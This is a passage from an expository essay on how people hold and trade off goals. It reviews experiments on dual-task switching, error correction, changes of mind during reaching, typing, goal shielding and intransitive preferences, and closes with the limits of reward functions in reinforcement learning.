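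Stored memories probably explain more of these results than rules held in mind do, though they do not obviously explain why crosstalk disappears with six rules. Event files are memories of this kind, so the findings fit GOALIATH's mechanism quite well, but they fit less well with the claim that several goals are active together, because a stored event can keep activating its features after the goal is no longer active.

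### Representing two tasks as a pair

Participants in these experiments also have to know which two tasks to perform and in what order. Patricia Hirsch and Iring Koch argue that people represent this information separately, at a higher level than the rules of either task. Their main evidence comes from experiments in which people switch between pairs of tasks.

In one such experiment, participants heard a high or low tone and saw a picture of a can or a cup with a handle on one side. They always judged the tone first. A cue at the start of each trial indicated whether they should then judge the object or the side of its handle. When this second task differed from the one on the previous trial, people performed it 184 milliseconds more slowly, and their error rate on it was 3.3 percentage points higher. They were also 119 milliseconds slower to judge the tone, although that task was the same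 on every trial.

These losses are the task-pair switch cost. Hirsch and Koch infer that people represent the tone task and the picture task together as a pair, and need time to replace one pair with another. A picture task came before the tone on every trial, so the switch cost can't come from having just performed something other than the tone task. It also doesn't come only from seeing a new cue, because it remained when Hirsch, Roesch and Koch (2020), in *Evidence for a multicomponent hierarchical representation of dual tasks*, used two cues for each pair so that the cue could change while the pair stayed the same.

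In another experiment, a cue sometimes appeared with no tone or picture after it, so people could prepare a pair of tasks but not perform it. The switch cost on the next trial was about as large as usual. People therefore seem to activate the pair in advance, and the cost doesn't depend on having just performed it. *Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts* suggests that people do this because they need to know which two tasks are due in order to coordinate the steps of each.

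People may judge the tone more slowly for a simpler reason, one that doesn't require them to represent the two tasks as a pair. If they prepare for the second task before they respond to the first, as Ellenbogen and Meiran's account implies, a new second task will take longer to prepare and may delay everything after it.

Experiments on the order of tasks are more convincing because the two tasks never change. In one, people judged a letter (B or D) and the colour of a rectangle (blue or pink), and a cue indicated which to judge first. When the order changed from the previous trial, they were 124 milliseconds slower in the first task and 117 in the second. The first task was then the one they had just done, which should have made it easier, so preparing a new task can't explain the delay. People must therefore represent something about how the two tasks are arranged. In other experiments,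 the delay was smaller when people had more time to prepare for the new order.

Hirsch and Koch describe three ways in which these representations might fit together. The task pair could be at the top of a hierarchy, with the task order below it and the rules of each task at the bottom. Pair and order could also be separate representations at the same level, or parts of a single representation. Researchers have mostly studied pairs and orders in separate experiments, so they can't yet tell which arrangement is right.

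Hirsch and Koch define a higher level as information that people must have before they can use the information below it. For example, a driver has to know that the aim is to start the car before releasing the clutch and pressing the accelerator. This is a weaker relation than one goal containing or controlling another. But the order experiments provide some evidence of control, because performance at the lower level changed when the experimenters changed the supposed higher level.

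Switching to a different pair of tasks usually slows people by about the same amount whether or not the two tasks overlap closely in time. This suggests that people choose the pair before they begin to select the first response. Both stimuli can then still activate responses at the same time, so crosstalk between responses is not evidence against a hierarchy that places the pair above the individual tasks.

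In one of Hommel and Eglau's experiments, participants also had to remember a list of digits while doing the two tasks. They gave the two responses in the wrong order on only 2.2% of trials, but planning the order did not stop the word in the second task from affecting the key press in the first. Participants pressed the key 145 to 180 milliseconds sooner when the word matched the colour.

Hommel's view that many features compete at once therefore fits how people select single responses, but his rejection of recognisable hierarchies is harder to square with the experiments on task order. The hierarchy in those experiments is shallow, though, and the experimenter imposes it by cueing people on which tasks to do and when. Someone who makes dinner while helping a child with homework gets no such cues and may not organise the two activities hierarchically.

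People may also represent two tasks as a pair and still have a separate goal for each. Janczyk and Kunde (2020) propose that people are doing two tasks if they pursue two separable goals and evaluate their behaviour against each. By this definition, a driver who uses both feet but cares only whether the car moves off is doing one task. In the experiment with the lights, the computer showed participants after every trial whether each response was correct, so they could succeed at one task and fail at the other.

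## How actions are corrected and redirected after a choice

Hommel thinks that options people have decided against still influence them all the time, and that possible actions go on competing after the decision and even during the movement. He is arguing against the Rubicon model, in which a decision ends the competition between wishes. Such influence would be more surprising than the effect two tasks have on each other when people do them within a second, because those people intend to do both.

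### What a decision is supposed to end

In the Rubicon model, people weigh their wishes and choose one, plan how to fulfil it, act, and then judge the result. Achtziger and Gollwitzer (2018), in *Motivation and volition in the course of action*, call the clear boundaries between these phases the model's major innovation. Before the decision, people ask how desirable and feasible each wish is. According to Heckhausen and Gollwitzer (1987), in *Thought Contents and Cognitive Functioning in Motivational versus Volitional States of Mind*, further deliberation is "precluded" after the decision, and people think about when and how to act.

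Heckhausen and Gollwitzer tested this with 82 female students who expected to take a test of creative storytelling. Half of them could choose between drab black-and-white pictures and detailed colour ones as the basis for their stories. The experimenter interrupted some students 90 seconds after they had seen samples, before they chose, and others 90 seconds after they chose, and asked what they had been thinking. Students who had not yet chosen averaged 3.34 on an index of thoughts about the choice, and those who had chosen averaged 0.79.

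The remaining 0.79 is about the same as the score of students who had just been assigned their pictures without a choice (0.84), though Heckhausen and Gollwitzer accept that some students may have kept pondering for a while. After choosing, the students thought very little about their stories and mostly about other things, such as the purpose of the experiment, so the decision stopped them weighing the options but led to little planning.

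In a second study, 64 women memorised lists of words. Those about to choose remembered more than at the start of the session (a span of 5.63 words, up from 5.13), while those who had already chosen did not improve (5.21, compared with 5.22 at the start). Heckhausen and Gollwitzer concluded that undecided people are more open to new information of any kind.

In the model, people can hold several intentions at once, and Gollwitzer (1990) writes in *Action Phases and Mind-Sets* that these may compete to be carried out. Which one a person acts on depends on how committed she is to each and how good the present opportunity is. Suppose a woman has decided both to finish a report and to phone her brother. At six o'clock the two intentions may well compete, but according to the model she won't reconsider whether phoning him is worth the trouble. The model is about decisions that people carry out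 over minutes or years, whereas most of Hommel's evidence against it comes from the fraction of a second around a single movement.

### Putting a wrong key press right

In 1966 Patrick Rabbitt studied people's errors in one task with four possible responses and two tasks with ten. When people pressed a wrong key and then the right one, the correction was 100 to 150 milliseconds faster than the same response on trials without an error. To correct themselves so quickly, people must have been close to selecting the right key when they pressed the wrong one. Hommel takes such corrections as a sign that people continue to deliberate after they have selected a response.

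Yeung and Summerfield (2012) report in *Metacognition in human decision-making* that Rabbitt compared error detection to voting in a committee. The first votes can produce a wrong decision, and the mistake becomes apparent as the rest come in. In line with this, people were worse at detecting their errors when the stimulus appeared only briefly, which gave them less to process afterwards.

Corrections also occur in the antisaccade task, in which people must look away from a spot that suddenly appears. They often glance at the spot first and then quickly look the other way. *LATER models of neural decision behavior in choice tasks* describes one possible explanation, a race between the two eye movements that continues after the wrong one has won.

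These findings count against any theory in which competition between responses ends as soon as one is selected. But Rabbitt's participants wanted to press the correct key throughout, and the late "votes" concerned only which key that was. A second goal should sometimes draw people away from the instructed response, whereas corrections bring them back to it. The glance at the spot may be an exception, because Hommel regards curiosity as a drive with its own criteria. Even then, curiosity would explain the error, and the correction would still serve the instructed goal.

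Corrections are still good evidence that people represent what they should have done. *What is left after an error?* notes that skilled typists correct themselves even when they can't see their hands or the text, and that people in reaction-time tasks do so without feedback. It also describes evidence that people who press the wrong key link the stimulus to the response they intended. The intended response must therefore be active during the error.

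### Why people slow down after an error

The slowing that follows an error is harder to interpret. The usual explanation is that people become more cautious and wait for more evidence, which should also make them more accurate. Notebaert, Houtman and colleagues (2009), in *Post-error slowing*, point out that most studies find no such improvement. They propose that errors slow people down because errors are rare, and rare events draw attention away from the task.

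In one experiment, students pressed one of four keys to report the colour of a square, then saw a letter indicating whether they were right. A program adjusted the colours' brightness to keep each student's accuracy near a set level. When students were right about 75% of the time, they were 25 milliseconds slower after an error than after a correct response. When they were right about 40% of the time, they were 50 milliseconds slower after a correct response than after an error. Greater caution after errors can't explain why they slowed more after correct responses.

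In a second experiment, 16 other students heard a meaningless tone after each response instead of feedback. They took 525 milliseconds to respond after a rare tone and 516 after a common one. Even without feedback, they also took about 25 milliseconds longer after an error than after a correct response. So surprise can slow people when they haven't made an error. But these students had to notice their own errors before they could be surprised by them.

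Adkins, Zhang and Lee (2024), in *People are more error-prone after committing an error*, removed slowing altogether by fixing the moment of the response. Participants had to press one of four keys two seconds after each trial began, and the symbol that told them which key to press appeared at a random point during those two seconds. The researchers could therefore measure accuracy after any amount of preparation. They described it with this formula:

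P(t) = α [1 − Φ((t − μ)/σ)] + β Φ((t − μ)/σ)

P(t) is the probability of a correct response after t milliseconds of preparation. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which here gives the share of trials on which the response is ready by time t. μ is the average preparation time, and σ is how much that time varies. People guess correctly with probability α when the response isn't ready, and press the correct key with probability β when it is.

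In the first experiment, μ was 523 ms, σ was 140 ms and β was 0.97. With four keys, a guess is right about a quarter of the time. After 523 ms, half the responses are ready, so people should be right on 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.97 = 61% of trials. After one second, nearly all responses are ready, and accuracy levels off at 97%.

Making an error did not reliably change how long people needed to prepare the next response, but it lowered β. β fell from 0.97 to 0.96 in the first experiment, and from 0.96 to 0.91 in another where the next trial began immediately. People often repeated the mistake they had just made, even with ample time to avoid it. A rival goal is an unlikely cause, because nobody in the experiment wanted to repeat a mistake. A recent memory linking the task to the wrong key would explain it better.

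On this view, slowing down may be a sensible reaction to being temporarily less reliable. Some studies find that people improve after an error. In *Cortical beta power reflects decision dynamics*, participants were slower but more accurate after an error, and distracting symbols influenced them less. *The Pupillary Orienting Response Predicts Adaptive Behavioral Adjustment after Errors* links surprise to caution, because people's pupil response to an error predicted how they adjusted afterwards. Several processes can cause slowing, and one of them needs only an unexpected event, so slowing is weaker evidence than self-correction that people compare their actions with a goal.

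### When people already know the response

In 1996 Hommel removed the choice from a reaction-time task by giving participants a cue before each stimulus that always indicated the correct response. They still responded faster when the stimulus appeared on the same side as the response. Hommel concluded that even after people decide on a response, information favoring a different one can still affect it.

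His conclusion depends on the common assumption that location affects response selection. If people had already selected the response, the location might instead have affected how readily they started the movement. Either way, irrelevant information can still influence a prepared action. But the light's location was not a goal, so the result is not evidence about whether a rejected goal keeps its influence.

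### Changes of mind in mid-movement

A key press is too brief to show much of what happens during it. In 2009, Arbora Resulaj and colleagues therefore had people report a decision by moving a handle to a target on the left or right, about 20 centimetres away. Participants watched a cloud of flickering dots and judged whether it was drifting left or right. The dots vanished as soon as the hand began to move. *Changes of Mind in an Attractor Network of Decision-Making* explains that a continuous movement like this lets researchers observe a change of mind directly. On some trials, the hand set off towards one target and then veered to the other.

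These changes went from the wrong target to the right one more often than the reverse. According to Yeung and Summerfield's account of the experiment, they tended to occur when the dots had by chance favoured the initial choice at first and the other one later. The dots were gone by the time the hand moved, so participants must have used information that had already reached their eyes but had not yet affected the decision.

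Resulaj and colleagues explained this with a model in which people add up noisy evidence until the total reaches a limit. Suppose evidence for "right" is positive, evidence for "left" is negative, and a person starts to move when the total reaches +10 or −10. The dots are drifting right, so each new sample adds 1 on average, though chance can make any sample much higher or lower. When the hand starts to move, eight samples are still on their way from the eye.

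In this example, all the numbers are invented. If chance has taken the total to −10, the hand sets off to the left, but the late samples bring the total to about −2 on average. Chance can then take it above zero, and if the person changes her mind at zero, the hand turns right. If the total was +10, the late samples raise it to about +18 on average, and she is very unlikely to turn back. She has one goal throughout, to report the direction of the dots.

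People sometimes change their minds without late evidence. In Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues' *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence* (2020), people did so even when they had no further evidence to process, mostly on trials where their first response had been slow. This suggests a second mechanism, but these participants too were only judging motion. In *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence*, four participants chose among four targets, each representing a direction and a level of confidence, and sometimes changed their confidence on the way to a target. A single process of adding up evidence could explain changes of mind about both direction and confidence.

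Hommel's argument depends on choices being influenced by something other than the direction of the dots, such as effort. In *Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making*, people who had started moving towards one target switched to the other less often when the targets were further apart. If they had cared only about being right, the distance should have made little difference. The criterion "easy" therefore seems to affect the choice even after the movement has begun.

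*A Hierarchical Attractor Network Model of perceptual versus intentional decision updates* goes further by testing whether people abandon an intention they have already formed. Participants first chose blue or green and said the colour silently to themselves. They then had to move to one of four targets, two of each colour, that matched both their chosen colour and the direction of the dots. Someone who set off for the blue target on the left and then saw that the dots were drifting right should have turned to the blue target on the right. Some participants went to the green target on the right instead. They did this less often if their intention was strong, and more often if keeping to their colour took more effort.

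Of the experiments on movement, this one comes closest to showing a competing demand overriding a decision already made. The participants had committed to blue and nothing they saw favoured green, but the effort of reaching blue was enough to change their minds. However, the commitment was weak, because they had made it a few seconds earlier and had no particular reason to care about the colour. The result is also consistent with people having one overall aim, such as completing each trial acceptably with little effort.

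In *Changes of Mind after Movement Onset*, Cos, Pezzulo and Cisek (2021) had people reach towards a wide target whose reward could vary from place to place. A mechanical device sometimes pushed their arm on the way. People were most likely to switch to the other option when both offered the same reward. The option they had rejected must still have had some value for them during the reach. However, both options offered the same kind of reward, so people could have been comparing two ways of achieving one goal.

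### Reaching towards two possible targets

In some experiments, people see two possible targets and have to start moving their hand before they learn which one is real. They often begin by moving towards the space between the targets. Many researchers concluded that the brain prepares a movement to each target and that the hand initially follows a blend of the two plans.

Aaron Wong and Adrian Haith proposed in 2017 that people who must start moving before they know which of two targets is real aim between them on purpose. If the targets are 30 degrees to the left and right of straight ahead, someone who starts straight ahead has to turn by about 30 degrees whichever target is real, while someone who guesses wrong has to turn by about 60. Aiming between the targets makes sense if there is time to turn, but at high speed it can mean missing both, and guessing is better. Wong and Haith varied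 the speed and found that people aimed between the targets only at the slower speeds, where doing so improved their performance. If two plans blended automatically, people should have aimed between the targets at high speed too.

In 2018 Brian Dekleva and colleagues looked for the two plans in the brain. Earlier recordings from monkeys' premotor cortex had seemed to show both at once, but researchers had usually averaged them over many trials. If a monkey plans to reach left on half the trials and right on the other half, the average will look like two simultaneous plans. Dekleva and colleagues recorded from many neurons at the same time, so they could examine single trials, and they usually found activity that matched a single reach. The monkeys seemed to pick one target and switch if necessary, while Wong and Haith's participants seemed to make one plan that allowed for both targets.

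Jason Gallivan and colleagues have defended the idea of parallel plans with evidence about both the hand's direction and how strongly people correct a disturbed movement. A plan determines both. In 2016 they found that when either of two targets might be the real one, people corrected disturbances with a strength between those they used for each target alone. In 2017 they gradually changed where people had to move their hand to reach each target they saw, without telling them. The hand then started out between the two required movements, not between the two visible positions. People must therefore have translated the possible targets into movements before they knew which one was real.

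The second result is the stronger reply because it rules out the idea that people aimed at the midpoint of what they saw. But someone making a single plan for an uncertain target would also need to know both required movements, and might well choose a medium strength of correction. In 2021, Laith Alhussein and Maurice Smith designed experiments in which averaging two plans would lead to different movements from making the best single plan. People's movements matched the best single plan. The behavioural evidence now favours a single plan, though people may still work out several movements while forming it.

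GOALIATH does not obviously depend on parallel plans. It holds that event files compete until one wins, so a movement halfway between two files would fit the theory awkwardly. Everyone in these experiments also had a single goal, to hit whichever target turned out to be real, and the dispute is about how many movements people prepare for that goal.

### Two levels of control in typing

Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump's typing experiments are more informative about how goals might be arranged. Logan and Crump describe skilled typing as two loops, one inside the other. In the outer loop, the typist reads or thinks of the text and settles on the next word. The inner loop turns that word into keystrokes. The typist checks the outer loop by looking at the screen and the inner loop by the feel and movement of the fingers.

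In 2010 Logan and Crump separated these two sources of information. Skilled typists typed words on a computer that secretly corrected some of their errors and inserted errors into some words they had typed correctly. The experimenters asked the typists whether they had made errors and measured how fast they typed afterwards.

| What the typist did | What the screen showed | What the typist usually reported | Typing speed afterwards |
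|---|---|---|---|
| Typed an error | The error | An error | Slower |
| Typed an error | The correct word | No error | Slower |
| Typed the correct word | An error | An error | No slowing |

Typists blamed themselves for errors the computer had inserted and took credit for its corrections, but their typing slowed only after errors they had actually made. If people had a single way of detecting errors, their reports and their typing speed should have changed together.

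The result is also hard to explain by surprise alone. An error inserted on the screen should be about as unexpected as a real one, yet it did not slow the typists' fingers. Surprise could explain this only if typists react separately to unexpected keystrokes and unexpected words.

The research on how people describe their actions showed only that they move from one level to another. The 2010 experiment shows two levels operating at the same time, each with its own check. A nested test-operate-test-exit loop would produce this result, but a theory with one comparison between predicted and actual effects would need a second comparison to explain it.

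A typist's choice of word determines a whole series of keystrokes that she need not think about. This is better evidence that one level controls the other than the existence of two separate checks, which does not prove control. In an earlier experiment, Logan and Crump asked typists to type only the letters they normally typed with one hand. The typists slowed down and made more errors, apparently because skilled typists don't normally keep track of which hand types which letter. The outer loop therefore seems to specify the word, while the inner loop selects the fingers.

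People can repair an action at the lower level without being able to report it. In *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*, typists failed to report 23% of their 2,023 successful attempts to correct an error and 11% of their 1,835 unsuccessful ones. Some typists may have noticed a correction but forgotten it before they were asked. The difference between successful and unsuccessful attempts makes sense if typists rely on the screen, because an unsuccessful attempt leaves a visible error.

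The typing experiment is good evidence for a control hierarchy, though a limited one. The hierarchy has two levels, people build it through years of practice, and a word determines its letters far more strictly than a holiday determines what to pack. The experiment does not show whether the typist's reasons for writing the text also form a hierarchy.

### Holding on to a chosen goal

Holton, Niv and O'Reilly (2025), in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, review evidence that people usually stay with a goal they have chosen even when leaving it would earn them more. If unrelated criteria competed all the time, people might be expected to switch as soon as something better came along. People may stay partly because they hate to waste what they have already invested, but they also tend to stay before they have invested anything. In one of the reviewed studies, adults and children chose between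 two goals and learned the costs either before or after choosing. Those who learned the costs afterwards tended to keep their first choice.

A decision can also change how people and animals treat time they have already spent. In *Sensitivity to Sunk Costs Depends on Attention to the Delay*, mice, rats and humans first considered an offer and, if they accepted it, waited for the reward. Time already spent made them less willing to leave, but only after they had accepted. The paper compares this change to crossing a "mental Rubicon", which is closer to what Heckhausen and Gollwitzer meant than anything in the experiments with keys.

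In 2002 James Shah, Ron Friedman and Arie Kruglanski proposed that people protect a goal by suppressing its rivals, a process they called goal shielding. In six studies they found that when people had one goal in mind, their other goals came to mind less easily. The effect was stronger when people were more committed to the first goal and when the other goals served the same purpose. It was weaker when the other goals would help with the first.

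This last pattern is a problem for Hommel, who holds that a criterion's influence depends on how active it is and not on its relation to other criteria. If Shah and colleagues are right, the relation between two goals helps determine how active each one is. Hommel could reply that suppression lowers a criterion's activation and that the competition then proceeds as he describes, but he would have to add suppression to his theory. The evidence warrants some caution, because Shah and colleagues primed people with goals and measured how fast they recognised words, and goal priming has a poor replication record.

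A more recent experiment by Holton and colleagues measured choices directly. Participants worked step by step towards a goal while the values of that goal and its alternatives changed independently. Switching was sometimes the best decision, but participants paid less attention to the alternatives as they progressed. The most committed participants were also the worst at reporting what they had seen of the alternatives. However, they did respond when their own goal lost value.

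Competition between options could produce some of the difference between the effects of losses to the chosen goal and gains to its rivals, even without shielding. In the small model of the hungry woman's evening, a rival takes over only if its input is larger than the active option's input multiplied by β, the strength of inhibition. Suppose β is 1.5, the active option has an input of 0.8 and the rival has an input of 0.6. The rival takes over if it rises above 1.2, a gain of 0.6. It also takes over if the active option falls below 0.4, a loss of only 0.4. Losses therefore count for more than gains in a model that contains no shielding. But the model doesn't explain why committed people saw less of the alternatives, so Holton and colleagues' evidence about attention supports shielding better than their evidence about choices does.

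The shielding is also incomplete. Researchers call it motivational interference when, for example, a student who has decided to study keeps thinking about the friends she could be meeting. *App-Based Habit Building Reduces Motivational Impairments During Studying* notes that such thoughts can disturb the chosen activity, especially when the other activity is more attractive. The thoughts come from a rival goal that still has influence after the decision, and they give her no new evidence about how to study. Hommel predicts this continued influence, while the strict version of the Rubicon model rules it out.

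Holton, Niv and O'Reilly think the strict model's main difficulty is explaining how people ever give up a goal. If deliberation stops at the decision, a person could never find out that she ought to deliberate again. They suggest that people monitor whether the current goal is going well enough, for example by comparing its progress with what they expected, and reconsider the alternatives only when it isn't. Animals seem to use a similar rule when foraging, leaving a patch of food once it yields less than the average for their surroundings. A person following this rule would still have her other goals but would usually ignore them.

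People are often far more flexible about how to reach a goal than about the goal itself. Holton and colleagues give the example of someone who has decided to make lasagne but finds that her usual shop has run out of pasta sheets. She may drive to a shop further away without considering a different recipe. Her behaviour makes more sense if the choice of dish limits which actions she considers, as a higher goal would. If "easy" and "edible" competed with "lasagne" at each moment, we would expect her to often buy the ingredients for another dish, such as a curry.

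## When an agent with many criteria can be modelled as having one goal

Suppose a woman accepts a job because it pays well, is close to home and would please her mother. These reasons have little in common, but if she always trades pay, distance and her mother's approval at the same rates, an economist can describe her as maximising a single quantity. A person's choices can therefore be consistent even when her criteria have unrelated sources. Mathematical work on choice gives the conditions under which such a description is possible, and experiments with gambles give some idea of how often people's choices meet them.

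### Many criteria, one ranking

A person's preferences are transitive if, whenever she prefers x to y and y to z, she also prefers x to z. Tversky (1969) explains in *Intransitivity of Preferences* that a utility function can describe only transitive preferences, because it gives preferred options higher numbers, and if x's number is higher than y's and y's is higher than z's, then x's must be higher than z's.

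With a finite number of options, transitivity is also enough to guarantee a utility function. Suppose a woman can choose between any two options and never finds them equally good. Give each option one point for every other option she prefers it to. If she prefers x to y, then by transitivity she also prefers x to everything that y beats, so x has at least one more point than y, and the points are a utility function.

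A weighted sum always produces transitive choices because it gives each option a single number. In this invented example, a woman is deciding how to spend her evening. The numbers in the table show how well each option meets each criterion.

| Option | Food (weight 0.5) | Company (weight 0.4) | Ease (weight 0.3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a takeaway alone | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.68 |
| B: cooking for friends | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
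| C: visiting a neighbour | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.54 |

She prefers B to A and A to C, and therefore B to C. Her ranking is consistent even though her three criteria come from hunger, loneliness and fatigue.

In the small model of competing options, weak inhibition led to the same choices as a weighted sum. This is awkward for Hommel, who expects composites of criteria to produce behaviour that need not be coherent. Inconsistency has to come from something other than having several criteria, such as changing weights, strong inhibition or a different way of comparing the options.

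### Choosing in a circle

Suppose the woman instead compares two options at a time and picks whichever is better on most of the criteria. From best to worst, her options rank ABC on food, BCA on company, and CAB on ease. A beats B on food and ease, B beats C on food and company, and C beats A on company and ease, so whichever option she has, she would rather have one of the others.

The majority rule ignores how much better one option is than another, but taking the size of the differences into account does not always help. Tversky analysed a general rule in which a person prefers x to y if

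Σ_i φ_i(u_i(x) − u_i(y)) > 0

Here u_i(x) is the value of x on criterion i, and the function φ_i converts a difference in value into an advantage or disadvantage. Tversky proved that with three or more criteria, this rule guarantees transitive choices only if every φ_i is linear, so that doubling a difference doubles the advantage. The rule is then equivalent to a weighted sum.

For example, suppose all three criteria count equally and the woman takes the square root of each difference. Compared with B, option A is better by 0.4 on food and 0.6 on ease, and worse by 1 on company. She prefers A, because 0.63 + 0.77 − 1 = 0.40. Comparing B with C and C with A involves the same three differences, so she again chooses in a circle, this time using all the information in the table. With a linear rule, each comparison would give 0.4 + 0.6 − 1 = 0, and she would be indifferent.

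Tversky describes a man who intends to buy the basic model of a car for $2,089. He adds power steering, a radio, better brakes and other extras, each of which seems worth its small cost. The car now costs $2,593, and he would rather have the basic model. In theory, others could exploit such a person as a "money pump". If the woman plans to cook for friends, she would in theory pay a little to switch to the takeaway, a little more to visit the neighbour instead, and more again to return to cooking.

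Even so, Tversky doubted that intransitive choice is necessarily irrational. Comparing two cars feature by feature is easier than working out the total value of each, and the shortcut may serve people well as long as nobody designs the options to exploit it.

### Counting hunger as part of the situation

Changing weights can also make choices look circular. Suppose a snack lowers the weight of food from 0.5 to 0.1. The totals become 0.28 for the takeaway, 0.46 for cooking and 0.54 for the neighbour. An observer might see the woman choose cooking over the takeaway, the takeaway over the neighbour, and later the neighbour over cooking. Her preferences would look intransitive to an observer who did not know about the snack, even though they were consistent at each moment.

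Consistency returns if the observer counts her hunger as part of the situation. If h stands for the weight of food, one utility function covers both times:

U(option, h) = h × food + 0.4 × company + 0.3 × ease

The formula also predicts that, as her hunger fades, she will start to choose the neighbour over the takeaway when h falls below 0.36, and over cooking when h falls below about 0.23. If the switch from cooking came first, the formula would be wrong. An experimenter could test this by offering her each pair of options at different times after a meal.

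The problem with this method is that similar additions could make any behaviour look consistent. If the woman chose the neighbour over the takeaway when she was very hungry, the observer could say that she likes the neighbour more on Tuesdays, or in the rain. A model with a separate utility for every occasion would fit whatever she did and predict nothing. Hunger is a reasonable addition because an experimenter can measure or change it independently of the choice it is supposed to explain.

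### Do people choose in circles?

Tversky looked for intransitive choices by offering students five gambles. Gamble a had a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each later gamble offered 25 cents less but had one more chance in 24 of winning, up to gamble e, which had an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. The students saw the chance of winning only as a black sector on a disc. Tversky expected some of them to ignore small differences in probability and choose the larger prize, but choose the better chance when the difference was large.

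He tested 18 students in a preliminary session and selected eight whose choices fitted this pattern. Each then chose between every pair 20 times over five weekly sessions. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but also chose e over a 85% of the time. By Tversky's analysis, five of the eight students were significantly intransitive. When he explained transitivity to them afterwards, they were almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

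The percentages could mislead, though, if the students' preferences varied from one occasion to another. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), imagine an adviser who meets a student three times a week, always at the place nearest to where she has just taught. Her ranking of the places is ABC on Mondays, BCA on Wednesdays and CAB on Fridays. Over many weeks she prefers A to B two thirds of the time, and likewise B to C and C to A. These are the same three rankings as the woman's, but the adviser's preferences are never intransitive because she uses only one ranking a day, while the woman combines all three in a single choice.

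Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested for patterns that no mixture of transitive rankings could produce. If a person prefers A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, both preferences must hold together at least 80% of the time, so she must prefer A to C at least that often. In general, with P(AB) standing for the probability of choosing A over B,

P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) ≤ 1

The adviser's choices give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, just within the limit. By this test, only one of Tversky's eight students was clearly intransitive, and a second was borderline. Regenwetter and colleagues also ran a new experiment with 18 students, whom they did not select in advance. One was significantly intransitive when choosing between cash gambles, and none was when the prizes were things like books or film rentals.

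Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that the evidence for intransitive preferences was "underwhelming" but showed that this test can miss them. Suppose someone makes all three choices 100 times. On 66 occasions she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and on the other 34 she prefers the reverse. Every set of choices is circular, yet the formula gives 0.66 + 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.98, which is within the limit. Birnbaum recommends examining which choices people make together, but the records needed to do this for Tversky's students no longer exist.

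Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, reanalysed Tversky's experiment and four replications with models that allow for circular choices. They found strong support for an intransitive model in 35% of the 116 participants by Tversky's criterion, and in 23% by the stricter criterion of Regenwetter and colleagues. These percentages count 26 people without usable data as transitive. Two of the original experiments had screened them out as unlikely to be intransitive. *Risky decision making* (2016) had reported that recent studies did not replicate Tversky's pattern. Even in the reanalysis, only one of Regenwetter's 18 students met the stricter criterion.

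Ranyard and colleagues also used each person's choices in a separate test to predict who would choose in a circle. They predicted intransitivity by Tversky's criterion in 29 people and found strong support for it in 20 of them. They did not predict it in another 31 people and found it in five of those. Such predictions should not work if the circles came only from chance. A stable mixture of transitive rankings could still explain some of the circles, because such a mixture can meet Tversky's criterion, as the adviser's choices do.

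These results suggest that a substantial minority of people choose intransitively when experimenters design the options to encourage it. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* reports similar conclusions from experiments by Butler and Pogrebna. They used sets of three gambles in which the first is likely to pay more than the second, the second more than the third, and the third more than the first. They attributed the resulting circular choices to intransitive preferences rather than errors.

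However, everyone choosing between cash gambles wanted money. The circles came from how people weighed the size of a prize against the chance of winning it, so they are not evidence that people have goals with unrelated sources. According to *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, circles may also occur when an experiment mixes different motivations in one test. Those circles would be more relevant to Hommel's theory, but the paper notes that violations of transitivity are relatively rare.

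### Counting the rankings behind a pattern of choice

If one ranking can't explain someone's choices, several might. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) asked how many are needed. In one of their examples, a diner chooses chicken when the menu offers only steak and chicken, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. No single ranking can explain both choices, but two can, and that explanation makes sense if the diner takes frog's legs as a sign of a good kitchen.

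Kalai and colleagues proved that N − 1 rankings can explain any pattern of choices among N options. Let b be an option the person does not choose from the full menu. For every other option, construct a ranking with that option first and b second. If the person chooses something other than b from any menu, the ranking with that choice at the top explains it. If she chooses b, the menu must be missing at least one option, and the ranking with the missing option at the top puts b ahead of everything left.

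With ten dishes, nine rankings could therefore explain even random choices. Kalai and colleagues also showed that as the number of options grows, the proportion of possible choice patterns that need fewer than N − 1 rankings falls towards zero. They treat the menu as a "state of the world" that determines which ranking applies, much as hunger determined how much weight food received. They consider an explanation less meaningful the more rankings it needs.

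But the number of rankings needed to model a person's choices is a poor guide to how many criteria the person has. If someone always takes the second-largest slice of cake, a simple wish not to look greedy explains the behaviour. Yet modelling that person's choices from subsets of N slices requires log₂ N rankings, rounded up, which is three for eight slices.

A voter who always chooses the middle candidate on a left-right scale is an even clearer example. When there are many candidates, explaining this voter's choices takes almost as many rankings as there are candidates. Kalai and colleagues suggest that two opposed criteria, balanced against each other in every choice, might explain the behaviour better. Their method applies only one ranking to each choice, whereas Hommel's criteria all operate together. A composite of a few criteria can therefore be a simpler model than a long list of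 separate goals.

### What rewards can express

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, define a single goal differently. A reward function assigns a number to each experience, and the agent's goal is to maximize the expected total, usually with later rewards counting for less. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) reviews which aims such a function can express.

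A policy is a rule that specifies what an agent does in every situation. In 2021 Abel and colleagues asked whether, however an agent's possible policies are divided into acceptable and unacceptable ones, some reward function gives every acceptable policy a higher expected total reward than every unacceptable one. They proved that in some environments no such function exists for certain divisions if rewards depend only on the present situation.

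Suppose a man has a hot drink in a café every morning and another in his office every afternoon. He doesn't mind whether he drinks tea or coffee, as long as he has the same drink in both places. Let T₁ and C₁ be the rewards for tea and coffee in the café, and T₂ and C₂ the rewards in the office. The two acceptable policies earn T₁ + T₂ and C₁ + C₂, while the two unacceptable ones earn T₁ + C₂ and C₁ + T₂. Both pairs add up to T₁ + C₁ + T₂ + C₂, so the acceptable policies cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones.

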